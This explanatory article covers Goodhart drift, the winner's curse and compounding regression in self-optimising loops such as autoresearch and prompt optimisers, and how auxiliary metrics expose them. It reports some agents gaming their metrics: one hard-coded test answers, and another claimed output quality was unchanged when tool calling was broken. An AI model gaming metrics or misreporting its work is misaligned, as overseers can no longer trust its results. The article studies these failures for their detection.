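# Goodhart drift and compounding regression in self-optimising loops, and how auxiliary metrics detect them

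## Loops that optimise themselves, and the gap between score and goal

A self-optimising loop is an automated procedure for improving a system by repeated trial. It changes the system, runs a test that yields a score, keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it if not, then starts again from the version it kept. Engineers use such loops to tune the training of language models, speed up programs and rewrite the instructions given to AI agents (language models that act through tools such as a code editor). The people who set up a loop usually cannot fully measure their goal, which is what they want from the system, so they give the loop a target metric, a score that stands in for the goal. The loop keeps or undoes changes based only on this metric, so the score can keep improving while the system stops getting better at what its designers wanted, or gets worse.

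### The parts of the loop

One pass through the loop is a round. A proposer, now often a language model, writes one or more candidate changes to the incumbent, the version the loop currently keeps. The loop scores each candidate on the target metric. A gate, which may be a simple comparison or a longer series of tests, determines whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. The next round starts from whichever version was kept, including everything earlier rounds put into it.

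*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) puts this into symbols. An artifact c, such as a prompt or a program, steers a solver that itself stays fixed. The true performance of the artifact, f(c), is the solver's expected success rate over all tasks of the relevant kind. Nobody can observe f(c) directly, so the loop runs the candidate c′ and the incumbent c on the same n sampled tasks and averages the differences:

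estimated gain = (1/n) × Σ [ r(c′, xᵢ) − r(c, xᵢ) ]

Here r is 1 when the solver succeeds on task xᵢ and 0 when it fails. The number of candidates per round and the number of rounds are both measures of optimisation pressure, which is how hard the loop pushes the target metric.

The estimate can differ from the true gain in f because n tasks are only a sample. Also, f is only the true value of the target metric, and success on those tasks may not be what the designers wanted.

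### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, published *autoresearch*, a small self-optimising loop with three main files (Karpathy, 2026). The first, prepare.py, downloads the training text and contains the evaluation code, and it stays fixed. The second, train.py, contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third, program.md, is a page of plain-language instructions that the human writes for the agent.

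The agent edits train.py, trains a small language model for five minutes on a single graphics processor, and checks its validation bits per byte (val_bpb). This is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. Counting bytes rather than word pieces keeps the comparison fair when an edit changes the model's vocabulary. If val_bpb has fallen, the agent keeps the edited train.py as the new baseline; otherwise it discards the edit. At five minutes a run, the agent completes about twelve experiments an hour and a hundred in a night. Karpathy acknowledges that the time limit makes the loop find the best model that one particular machine can train in five minutes, so results from different machines are not comparable.

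The loop produces real gains. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a two-day run of 700 experiments found 20 improvements, which also sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. The larger model had played no part in selecting the changes, so the gain was more than an artefact of the score. In a forum exchange (achierius and karpathy, 2026), Karpathy added that a later round cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's standard from 1.8 to 1.65 hours, partly through new architecture code rather than adjusted settings.

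Whether autoresearch improves *itself* depends on the definition. Kahn notes that the agent tunes a different and much smaller model. *Rehearse* (2026) counts it as a self-improving loop because in each iteration the agent improves the code it will run next, but distinguishes it from stronger versions that retrain the agent or rewrite the agent's own source code. The distinction matters less for the gap between score and goal than one might expect, because a score, a gate and an incumbent whose edits carry over to the next iteration are enough to produce that gap.

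The keep-or-revert rule compares one measurement of val_bpb with another, so an edit that lowers val_bpb but damages something else passes and stays in train.py for every later round. Verdent's *what is autoresearch karpathy*, a software vendor's guide, therefore overstates the rule's protection when it likens the rule to a ratchet and concludes that "no regression ever persists". The guide does mention a second criterion in program.md, that a tiny gain is not worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity, but the agent applies this by judgement and no script enforces it.

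### What loops change, and who does the scoring

A loop can edit more than a training script. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by what changes. Some loops update the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Others leave the weights alone and edit the scaffold around them: prompts, stored memory, tools, or the agent's entire control code. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo.

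*TDAD* (2026) reports a scaffold loop modelled on autoresearch. A coding agent made one change per round to a tool for preventing bugs, including the tool's written instructions. If the unit tests (small automatic checks on code) failed, the loop reverted the change. If they passed, it scored the change on 5 to 25 real software problems. Over 15 rounds the loop accepted four changes, and the share of problems solved rose from 12% to 60%. The most useful edit cut an instruction file from 107 lines to 20. With at most 25 problems, each one solved moves the score by at least four percentage points, so the evidence that the tool improved is stronger than the evidence for how much.

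Gates also differ in strictness. *TDAD* kept changes that left the share of problems solved unchanged, to allow exploration. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a stricter rule. A gain larger than twice the score's random variation passes directly, but a smaller one must hold up in a second run with a new random seed (the number that initialises the program's random choices).

The scorer may be a script, a test suite, another language model acting as judge, or a person. Ren and colleagues recount that the success of EURISKO, an early-1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on a user who interpreted its outputs and removed unproductive rules by hand. A human scorer can notice faults that no formula covers, but limits the loop to human speed. Autoresearch is appealing because it scores results automatically, without waiting for a person. Karpathy wrote, in a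 post that Kahn quotes, that agents can work on any metric "that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

Metrics that are easy to compute can leave out part of the goal. Willison (2026) describes how the programmer Dan Woods used a variant of autoresearch to make a very large language model run on a laptop. Woods wanted a fast model that still worked, but the score was speed. After 90 experiments the model produced more than 5.5 tokens (word pieces) per second, with most of its weights compressed to two bits each. The agent reported that output quality was indistinguishable from that of a four-bit version, but Willison found that the evaluations were described in little detail. Woods then discovered that the two-bit version had broken tool calling, the model's ability to invoke other programs, and went back to four bits at 4.36 tokens per second.

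### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. The original form of Goodhart's law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

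Neither version explains how the relationship fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen. All four can arise in autoresearch.

- Regressional Goodhart: choosing the candidates with the best proxy scores also chooses those with the luckiest errors. An early autoresearch run kept, as an improvement, an edit that merely changed the random seed from 42 to 137; in a later run that seed did not help.
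- Extremal Goodhart: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary training scripts, a lower loss after five minutes probably goes with a better model after a week, but a script tuned through thousands of rounds to learn as much as possible in five minutes may be an exception.
- Causal Goodhart: the optimiser's own intervention breaks the causal path that connected proxy and goal. If the person running autoresearch refilled the training data with text resembling the validation text, val_bpb would fall without the model having become more capable in general.
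- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the proxy. A coding agent bent on a lower number could have train.py read the validation text and train on it.

The regressional variant is the only one that no design can remove, because selecting on an inexact metric always selects partly for its error. Its size depends on how large the noise is relative to the available gains. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured this with 26 five-minute runs on a version of autoresearch for Apple computers. The same script under different seeds gave val_bpb scores with a standard deviation of 0.038. Halving the model's depth setting brought a gain about nine times that size, and halving the batch (the amount of text per training step) brought one about three times that size. Both gains are clearly larger than the noise, which hides the effects of finer adjustments. This standard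 deviation comes from one Mac mini and may be quite different on the hardware that Karpathy used.

An agent can produce the adversarial variant without malice, just by optimising the metric. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* when they ran the loop on software for recognising Quran verses. One of two coding agents lowered its error score largely by hard-coding the answers to individual test items. This is reward hacking, which means improving the target metric in ways that do not serve the goal.

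### Drift and compounding regression

Goodhart's law concerns a relationship between two quantities. A loop adds time, because each round selects again on the same proxy and builds on what the last one kept. Goodhart drift is a gap between the target metric and the goal that grows over repeated rounds. Write M for the target metric and G for the goal, both on a common scale where higher is better. After t rounds the gap is

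(Mₜ − M₀) − (Gₜ − G₀)

and drift means that it tends to widen as t increases. The goal need not be getting worse. It may be improving more slowly than the score, or have stopped improving. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example from loops that improve agents: the scores inside the loop rose round after round, and most of the gain disappeared when the researchers evaluated the same versions again with more care. There the gap lay between the measured score and its own true value. When it lies between the score and an unmeasured goal, measuring the score more carefully will not expose it.

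Compounding regression is the narrower and worse case. Accepted changes reduce quality or ability, later rounds inherit the losses, and the losses add up. "Regression" is used in the software sense of a change that breaks something that used to work. Suppose each kept edit lowers the model's accuracy by half a per cent of its current value on some task that val_bpb hardly reflects. Each edit would still pass the gate, and a loss that small would be hard to see in any single round. After 20 kept edits, the number in Karpathy's two-day run, the model would retain 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, of its original accuracy on that task.

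Regression to the mean, unlike compounding regression, is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one, with no change in the thing measured. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) shows it inside a loop for improving an agent. On a rerun, the success rate rose from 46.4% to 50.8% on tasks that the loop had selected for their failures, and fell from 100% to 92.9% on tasks that the agent had always solved. Comparing a new version with the old results would therefore have shown repairs and damage that the new version did not cause. Rerunning both versions under the same conditions removes this error, but a compounding regression still appears because the system itself has got worse.

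Neither "Goodhart drift" nor "compounding regression" is a settled technical term. Researchers describe the same events under other names, such as overoptimisation, specification gaming and the winner's curse, some of which cover only one of the mechanisms.

### Auxiliary metrics

An auxiliary metric, or side metric, is a measurement taken alongside the target metric but not used to train the system or to choose between candidate changes. Suppose that, after each five-minute run, autoresearch also logged the model's bits per byte on a collection of court judgments unrelated to its training and validation text. The gate would still depend only on val_bpb. If val_bpb kept falling over thirty accepted edits while the figure for the court judgments slowly rose, the researcher would have reason to examine those edits. Because no edit was accepted on the basis of the court-judgment figure, selection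 has had no direct chance to make it misleadingly low.

*CoTrace* (2026) reports a loop that works this way, improving an agent's model and the software around it together. The loop uses results on a set of 102 tasks to select which versions move forward. For that reason, the paper does not call them a test set. Separate benchmarks, which play no part in the loop's decisions, measure whether the gains carry over to other work.

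Whether a metric is auxiliary depends on how it is used, so the same number can be a target in one project and a side metric in another. *nanochat*, the larger project that Karpathy cut down to make autoresearch, ranks training recipes by how quickly a model overtakes GPT-2 on CORE, a benchmark score for language ability. CORE is part of the target there, but it would be auxiliary in autoresearch if it were logged beside val_bpb and not used by the gate. One score can improve while the other worsens. Between the first and second recipes on the *nanochat* leaderboard, val_bpb improved from 0.74833 to 0.74504 while CORE fell from 0.2585 to 0.2578. With the third recipe, val_bpb worsened and CORE improved. The differences are small and the recipes took different amounts of training time, so the table is poor evidence that val_bpb is misleading, but it shows why someone might want to log both.

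The unit tests in *TDAD* are not auxiliary metrics, because a change that fails them is rejected. Keeping a metric out of the gate's code is not enough to make it auxiliary, either. If the researcher read the court-judgment log every morning and rewrote program.md to bring the figure down, information about the metric would reach the loop through the researcher's decisions, and the metric would gradually become another target.

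## How selecting on a noisy score accepts harmful changes

A loop can accept harmful edits even when nobody games the score and the metric is right on average, because selection favours edits whose scores are raised by random error. This is regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as M = G + normal noise, where M is the metric and G is the goal. A short calculation gives the size of the effect.

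### What a measured gain is worth on average

Let g be the true effect of an edit, m the effect that the loop measures, and ε the error:

m = g + ε

Suppose that the true effects of proposed edits follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s². The error is also normal, with mean 0 and variance σ², and independent of g. The covariance of g and m is then s², because the error adds nothing to it, and the variance of m is s² + σ². For normal variables, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so

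E[g | m] = μ + h(m − μ), where h = s² / (s² + σ²)

The factor h is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between edits. Animal breeders use the same formula, with h as heritability, to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. If the error variance is four times the variance of the true effects, h is one fifth, and on average four fifths of an edit's measured advantage over the average edit is luck.

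If 100 candidates have true effects with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement error has variance 4, their measured effects have a standard deviation of √5, about 2.24. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured effect averages about 5.6. Its true effect averages a fifth of that, about 1.1. This is still better than choosing at random, which would give an average true effect of 0. More optimisation pressure increases the overestimate more than the true effect. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's measured effect averages about 7.2 and its true effect about 1.4.

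In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse. When several oil companies bid on a drilling site, the winner tends to be one that overestimated its value. Capen, Clapp and Campbell described the problem in a petroleum journal in 1971. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that a single decision-maker faces it too. Anyone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The expected gap between the top option's estimate and its true value shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations.

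### When most edits are harmful

In the example with 100 candidates, the average candidate does no harm. When the system is already well tuned, the average candidate may do harm, since most changes to such a system make it worse.

Suppose the true effects have mean −1 and variance 1, the error variance is still 4, and the gate keeps any edit with a measured gain above 0. About a third of the edits pass. Their average measured gain is +1.5, which is 2.5 above the mean of all proposals. Only a fifth of that advantage is real, so their average true effect is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. After ten accepted edits, the measured gains add up to about 15, but the system has actually lost about 5. The gate filters slightly, since 84% of proposals are harmful but only 71% of accepted edits are.

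These totals assume that effects add up and that each comparison has new error in both the incumbent's and the candidate's scores. Real edits can overlap or cancel out, although gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the gains from the roughly 20 edits in Karpathy's run were additive. The calculation also keeps the mean effect at −1, but a system that has got worse is usually easier to improve, which would slow the decline.

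Experiments support the assumption that most edits are harmful, at least for prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, and also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 percentage points. In replays of single decisions with 16 fresh tasks each, the keep-if-better rule accepted a change 44% of the time. Of the accepted changes, 58% were harmful, and the average decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points.

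The risk of accepting a harmful change probably grows as a run goes on. *Rehearse* analyses logs from an automated research system. The share of edits that improved the metric fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards, and their average improvement fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If the noise stays the same while real differences between edits shrink, h falls towards 0.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested self-editing loops where there was no large gain to find. Agents whose answers varied at random edited their own prompts, and a gate kept each edit that scored better on the same 40 problems. The loops accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72 to 100% of those edits brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest lost none.

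The evidence that performance actually declines is weaker than the evidence that gains are exaggerated. In exploratory runs for *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, models that sorted bank customers' messages lost 5.4 points over three runs. In eight pre-registered runs, the loss was only 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, while the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points. The loss may have been small because these loops reused the same 16 tasks every round, which violates the assumption that each round has fresh measurement error.

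### When the incumbent keeps a lucky score

Many loops record the incumbent's score once and compare every later candidate with it. If luck inflated that score, a better candidate can be rejected. For example, the winner of the 100 candidates had a recorded score of 5.6 but a true value of 1.1. A new candidate with a true value of 3.1 would be a large improvement, but with an error standard deviation of 2, it would beat the recorded score only about one time in ten.

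Reusing the same tasks has a similar effect, because the incumbent won partly by suiting those tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calls this lock-in. With 16 reused tasks, the incumbent's score in the second half of a run was inflated by about 14 points.

Lock-in blocks real improvements, but it also makes the loop less likely to accept harmful changes. When the researchers drew 64 new tasks every round instead of reusing the old ones, the loop accepted 33 changes over three runs instead of 16. The harmful share rose from 25% to 39%, and the final gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. Three runs in one setting are weak evidence, though the direction matches the calculation for mostly harmful edits. It is unclear how many good edits lock-in blocks. Late in the runs, 14% of candidates appeared to be up to 1.8 points better than the incumbent, and the loop accepted almost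 none of them, but differences that small were within the measurement error of the 600 held-out tasks.

### How much of a gain survives a second measurement

Some apparent gains occur without any change to the system. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested an untrained model twice on 200 maths problems, with one answer per problem. In the second test, it solved six problems it had failed in the first and failed nine it had solved. Much of this difference came from the server handling many requests at once, which can slightly alter a model's output. Sending the requests one at a time cut changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

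Training also adds noise. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained seven more small language models to check whether improvements as small as 0.3% were real, and found that the random initial weights mattered a good deal. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a larger test where researchers ran a training-speed benchmark's unchanged code 693 times. They estimated that a check with one seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements, even though the benchmark required a minimum gain of 64 training steps.

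For prompts, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* compares reported and real gains directly. GEPA, a prompt optimiser, picks the prompt with the best score on a set of validation tasks that it reuses throughout a run. The researchers scored its final prompts again on 600 other tasks (all gains in percentage points):

| Starting prompt | Task | Validation tasks | Reported gain | Gain on other tasks |
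|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | Question types | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| One sentence | Bank messages | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Already optimised | Question types | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Already optimised | Bank messages | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Already optimised | Question types | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Already optimised | Bank messages | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

About half of the gain carried over to other tasks when the starting prompt left much to improve, but less than a fifth did when GEPA started from an optimised prompt and had only 16 tasks. The gains on other tasks also differ between runs. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.8 to 5.1 points in GEPA's test scores across two or three seeds.

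A gain can also come from one particular program rather than from the idea it implements. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several programs for each of four machine-learning ideas on 18 classification tasks. They chose an idea by the average score of its five programs, then kept the best of the five. The chosen programs showed accuracy gains of about 0.7 and 1.5 points under two agent set-ups. On new data, the same programs gained 0.48 and 0.80 points, while newly written programs for the same ideas gained only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks account for most of the difference between the old and new programs, which was about 0.03 points on the median task. Rerunning the chosen programs with new seeds would have revealed little, since 69 to 83% of programs scored the same on all three seeds.

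Noise can also hide gains. An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate web pages, reported that a repair had failed in all 14 trials and concluded that training could not achieve the repair. Repeating one of those training procedures five times then gave success rates between 0 and 86%.

Other gains hold up well. Those from Karpathy's two-day run also held on a larger model. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) used an agent to develop controllers for two spacecraft manoeuvres, then reran the best ones on new seeds. For both manoeuvres, the improvement over the baseline was many times the measured seed noise.

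### Remedies and their price

The formula for E[g | m] also gives the right height for the bar. An edit's expected true effect is positive only if its measured gain exceeds −μσ²/s². When the average edit is harmless, that bar is 0 and keep-if-better is correct. In the example with mostly harmful edits it is 4. Averaging four runs per candidate, with four fresh runs of the incumbent, cuts the error variance from 4 to 1 and lowers the bar to 1. The same assumptions give the following results:

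| Runs per edit | Bar | Edits that pass | Average measured gain | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3% | +4.8 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 24% | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 8% | +1.6 | +0.3 |

Scoring each edit on four runs without raising the acceptance threshold still accepts edits that are slightly harmful on average. With single runs, a threshold of 4 makes the accepted edits beneficial, but only about one in 80 proposals passes. Combining four runs with a threshold of 1 yields about three times as much true improvement per run, even though it tests only a quarter as many proposals for the same number of runs.

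In practice, μ and s² are not known in advance, so *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* estimated them from pilot runs and used the estimates to set the threshold for accepting a change. This improved single decisions on fresh tasks, but over whole runs that reused 16 tasks, the calibrated gate finished 2.1 points below keep-if-better, a difference that could be chance. A standard significance test did worse on question classification, losing 7.4 points of gain with one model and 12.3 with another. Lock-in may already have provided much of the caution these gates were meant to add.

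ZayxShawn's gate adapts the number of tests to the evidence. It runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies the stake by 1.5 whenever only the candidate succeeds, and halves it whenever only the incumbent does. It accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however long the test runs. That limit applies to each candidate rather than to the whole run. In tests with one large improvement available, the gate accepted only that improvement, while 30 to 42% of the edits that keep-if-better accepted brought no real gain. However, the gate misses some small gains. Even a perfect candidate needs eight wins in a row to pass, and when ZayxShawn made the available improvement smaller, the gate secured 14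 of the 18 available points.

Re-scoring the incumbent alongside each candidate stops a lucky earlier score from favouring the incumbent. However, it requires extra evaluations and removes the accidental protection of lock-in, so it works best with a higher bar for accepting changes. Using more test tasks reduces the error directly. In the pre-registered runs, going from 16 to 256 tasks raised the smaller model's real gain on question classification from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but required sixteen times as much evaluation. The same increase made no clear difference on school maths.

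Letting the loop search on noisy scores and checking the result afterwards takes less compute. Jain and Linares rerun the best configuration on fresh seeds, then remove the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter. For prompt loops with 16 selection tasks, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* scored only the starting and current prompts on 64 tasks not used for selection. This took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still about as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, and the check stays unbiased only as long as nobody uses those 64 tasks to choose between prompts.

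Rerunning with new seeds averages out only the errors that change from run to run. If an edit to autoresearch's train.py happens to suit the validation text better than other text, val_bpb will improve on every seed, and the edit will pass no matter how many runs the gate requires.

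## How pressure on one target sacrifices what it leaves out

A loop can measure its target exactly and still do harm if the target leaves something out. Dan Woods's loop, for example, made a model faster but worsened its tool calling.

### Competition for a shared resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of such trades. The world has L attributes, and the goal U increases with each of them. Resource use C also increases with each attribute, so the limit C ≤ 0 prevents the optimiser from having more of everything. The target metric depends on only J < L of the attributes. The optimiser moves step by step through states within the limit, raising the target metric as far as it can.

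Suppose a language model has skill a on text like the validation text and skill b on court judgments. Both draw on the same limited capacity, so a² + b² can be at most 100, and neither can fall below 0. The goal is to maximise a + b, but the loop optimises only a. The model starts with a = 2 and a² + b² = 100.

| a (target) | b (left out) | a + b (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| 5.00 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
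| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9.00 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 9.80 | 2.00 | 11.80 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

At first, raising a improves the goal, because three more units of a reduce b by only 1.14 units. When a reaches 7.07, a small gain in one skill reduces the other by an equal amount, and the goal is at its maximum. Raising a by the last 0.2 units eliminates the remaining 2 units of b. Every measurement of a was exact.

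Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimiser settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If some of it were left, the optimiser could still exchange it for more of the target. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which this does unlimited damage:

- For every level u, the states that respect the limit and have U ≥ u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
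- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, any optimisation algorithm that keeps raising an increasing proxy for fewer than L attributes eventually brings U down to u or below, however low u is. In the table, b cannot fall below 0, so the goal ends only 1.8 below its starting value.

Diminishing returns are a typical reason the first condition holds. The condition fails if the limit is a + b ≤ 10, because a and b then always trade one for one and the goal loses nothing however far the optimiser goes. The optimiser also does no harm if it can raise the target while holding the omitted attributes constant. Small steps are also safe when the proxy contains the attributes that add most to the goal per unit of resource and the optimiser wastes nothing, but further steps stay safe only if someone updates the proxy as the state changes.

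The paper's own example is a system that recommends online content. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being) and the same sum-of-squares limit. Total utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy included.

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about pay. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) analysed an employee who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. If working more on one task makes effort on the other harder, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one, and a fixed wage can be the better contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a parallel with AI, where designers of reward functions, like designers of contracts, have to turn a goal into rules that capture only part of it. The nearest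 equivalent of a fixed wage in a self-optimising loop is less optimisation pressure.

### When large errors are rare but not rare enough

A metric can also fail without any competition for resources if it greatly overrates a few options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. Unlike the noise in a noisy score, ξ is a fixed property of each option, so measuring again gives the same ξ. They represent optimisation by keeping only the options with M above a threshold m, then raising m.

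If ξ is independent of G, the result depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly the probability of very large values shrinks. If G and ξ are both normally distributed, the average goal value of the surviving options, E[G | M > m], keeps rising with more pressure, although the correlation between M and G among them fades extremely slowly towards zero. If G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ξ is exponential with a small mean, the average goal value rises to about 1 minus that mean, and more pressure then neither raises nor lowers it.

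With a power-law discrepancy, more pressure does harm. Suppose that G is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that ξ is always at least 0.1, exceeding any larger x with probability (0.1/x)^2.5. M and G then have a correlation of 0.89 over all options, which would look excellent in a validation study. Yet the average goal value of the options kept changes as follows:

| Options kept | Average goal value |
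|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 0.14% | 0.64 |
| Top 9 in a million | 0.52 |

A very high M almost always comes from an extreme ξ, which is about as likely to belong to a bad option as to a good one. Extreme selection on M therefore yields options that are, on average, about as good as those chosen with no selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest √(1/ρ² − 1) as a rough lower limit on the share of options to keep in such cases, where ρ is the correlation over all options. For ρ = 0.9 that is the top 49%, and keeping only the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is cautious, since the average in the example keeps improving until only about the top 10% are kept. The danger disappears if the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy. Extreme scores then mostly belong to extremely good options, and the correlation approaches 1 as pressure increases.

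Independence is a strong assumption, and the trade between a and b violates it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without it the goal can fall without limit, even if ξ averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G. It is enough that ξ has its heaviest tail where G is worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define the possible outcomes without assuming independence:

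| Outcome | As m rises to its maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Corr(G, M given M > m) stays above 0; E[G given M > m] → maximum of G | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent discrepancy |
| Benign | Corr(G, M given M > m) → 0; E[G given M > m] → maximum of G | Normal goal with larger variance than the normal discrepancy |
| Weak | E[G given M > m] stays below some value short of the maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed independent discrepancy |
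| Strong | E[G given M > m] → minimum of G | Discrepancy tends to be largest where the goal is lowest |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang called the power-law case strong Goodhart because pressure eventually lowers the goal, but it is weak under the newer paper's definitions because the average settles at 0.5 rather than 0.

For normal variables with covariance c between G and ξ, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that

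E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (Var G + c) / (Var G + Var ξ + 2c)

When the covariance c is 0, the fraction equals h, the share of a measured advantage that is real when scores are noisy. If G varies more than ξ, the fraction is positive whatever the covariance, so the goal keeps rising with the metric. If ξ varies more, the fraction can be negative. For example, with Var G = 1, Var ξ = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so any rise in the metric lowers the goal on average, even without a heavy tail.

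Their example of the strong case has an exponential goal and a discrepancy ξ that tends to be large when the goal is small. If the chance that ξ exceeds x is (η/x)^k, where η is the smallest value of ξ, then E[G | M > m] shrinks towards 0 roughly as (η/m)^k. A larger k means a lighter tail, so in this example the expected goal shrinks faster when the tail is lighter. Checking the tail of the discrepancy is therefore not enough without also knowing how the discrepancy depends on the goal.

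### The rise and fall of the true reward

Researchers have measured these effects most closely in reward models, which learn from preference judgements to score another model's outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because the study needed far more judgements than the researchers could afford to buy from people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while recording the gold score.

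They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers measured pressure by the KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

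best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 147 answers and a gain of 1. At 60,000 answers the gain would be down to 0.66. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), but the formula cannot be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

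Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is strong evidence for the formula in this set-up. Larger proxy reward models had smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A penalty on KL divergence only had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this depends on training settings. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

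The curve shows averages over many questions, so a single question may not follow it. One example is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the winning answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

Independent normal noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because the true reward would then keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the model learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra words no longer help. The experiment cannot be used to measure differences between the gold model and what people really want, and its language models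 were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation.

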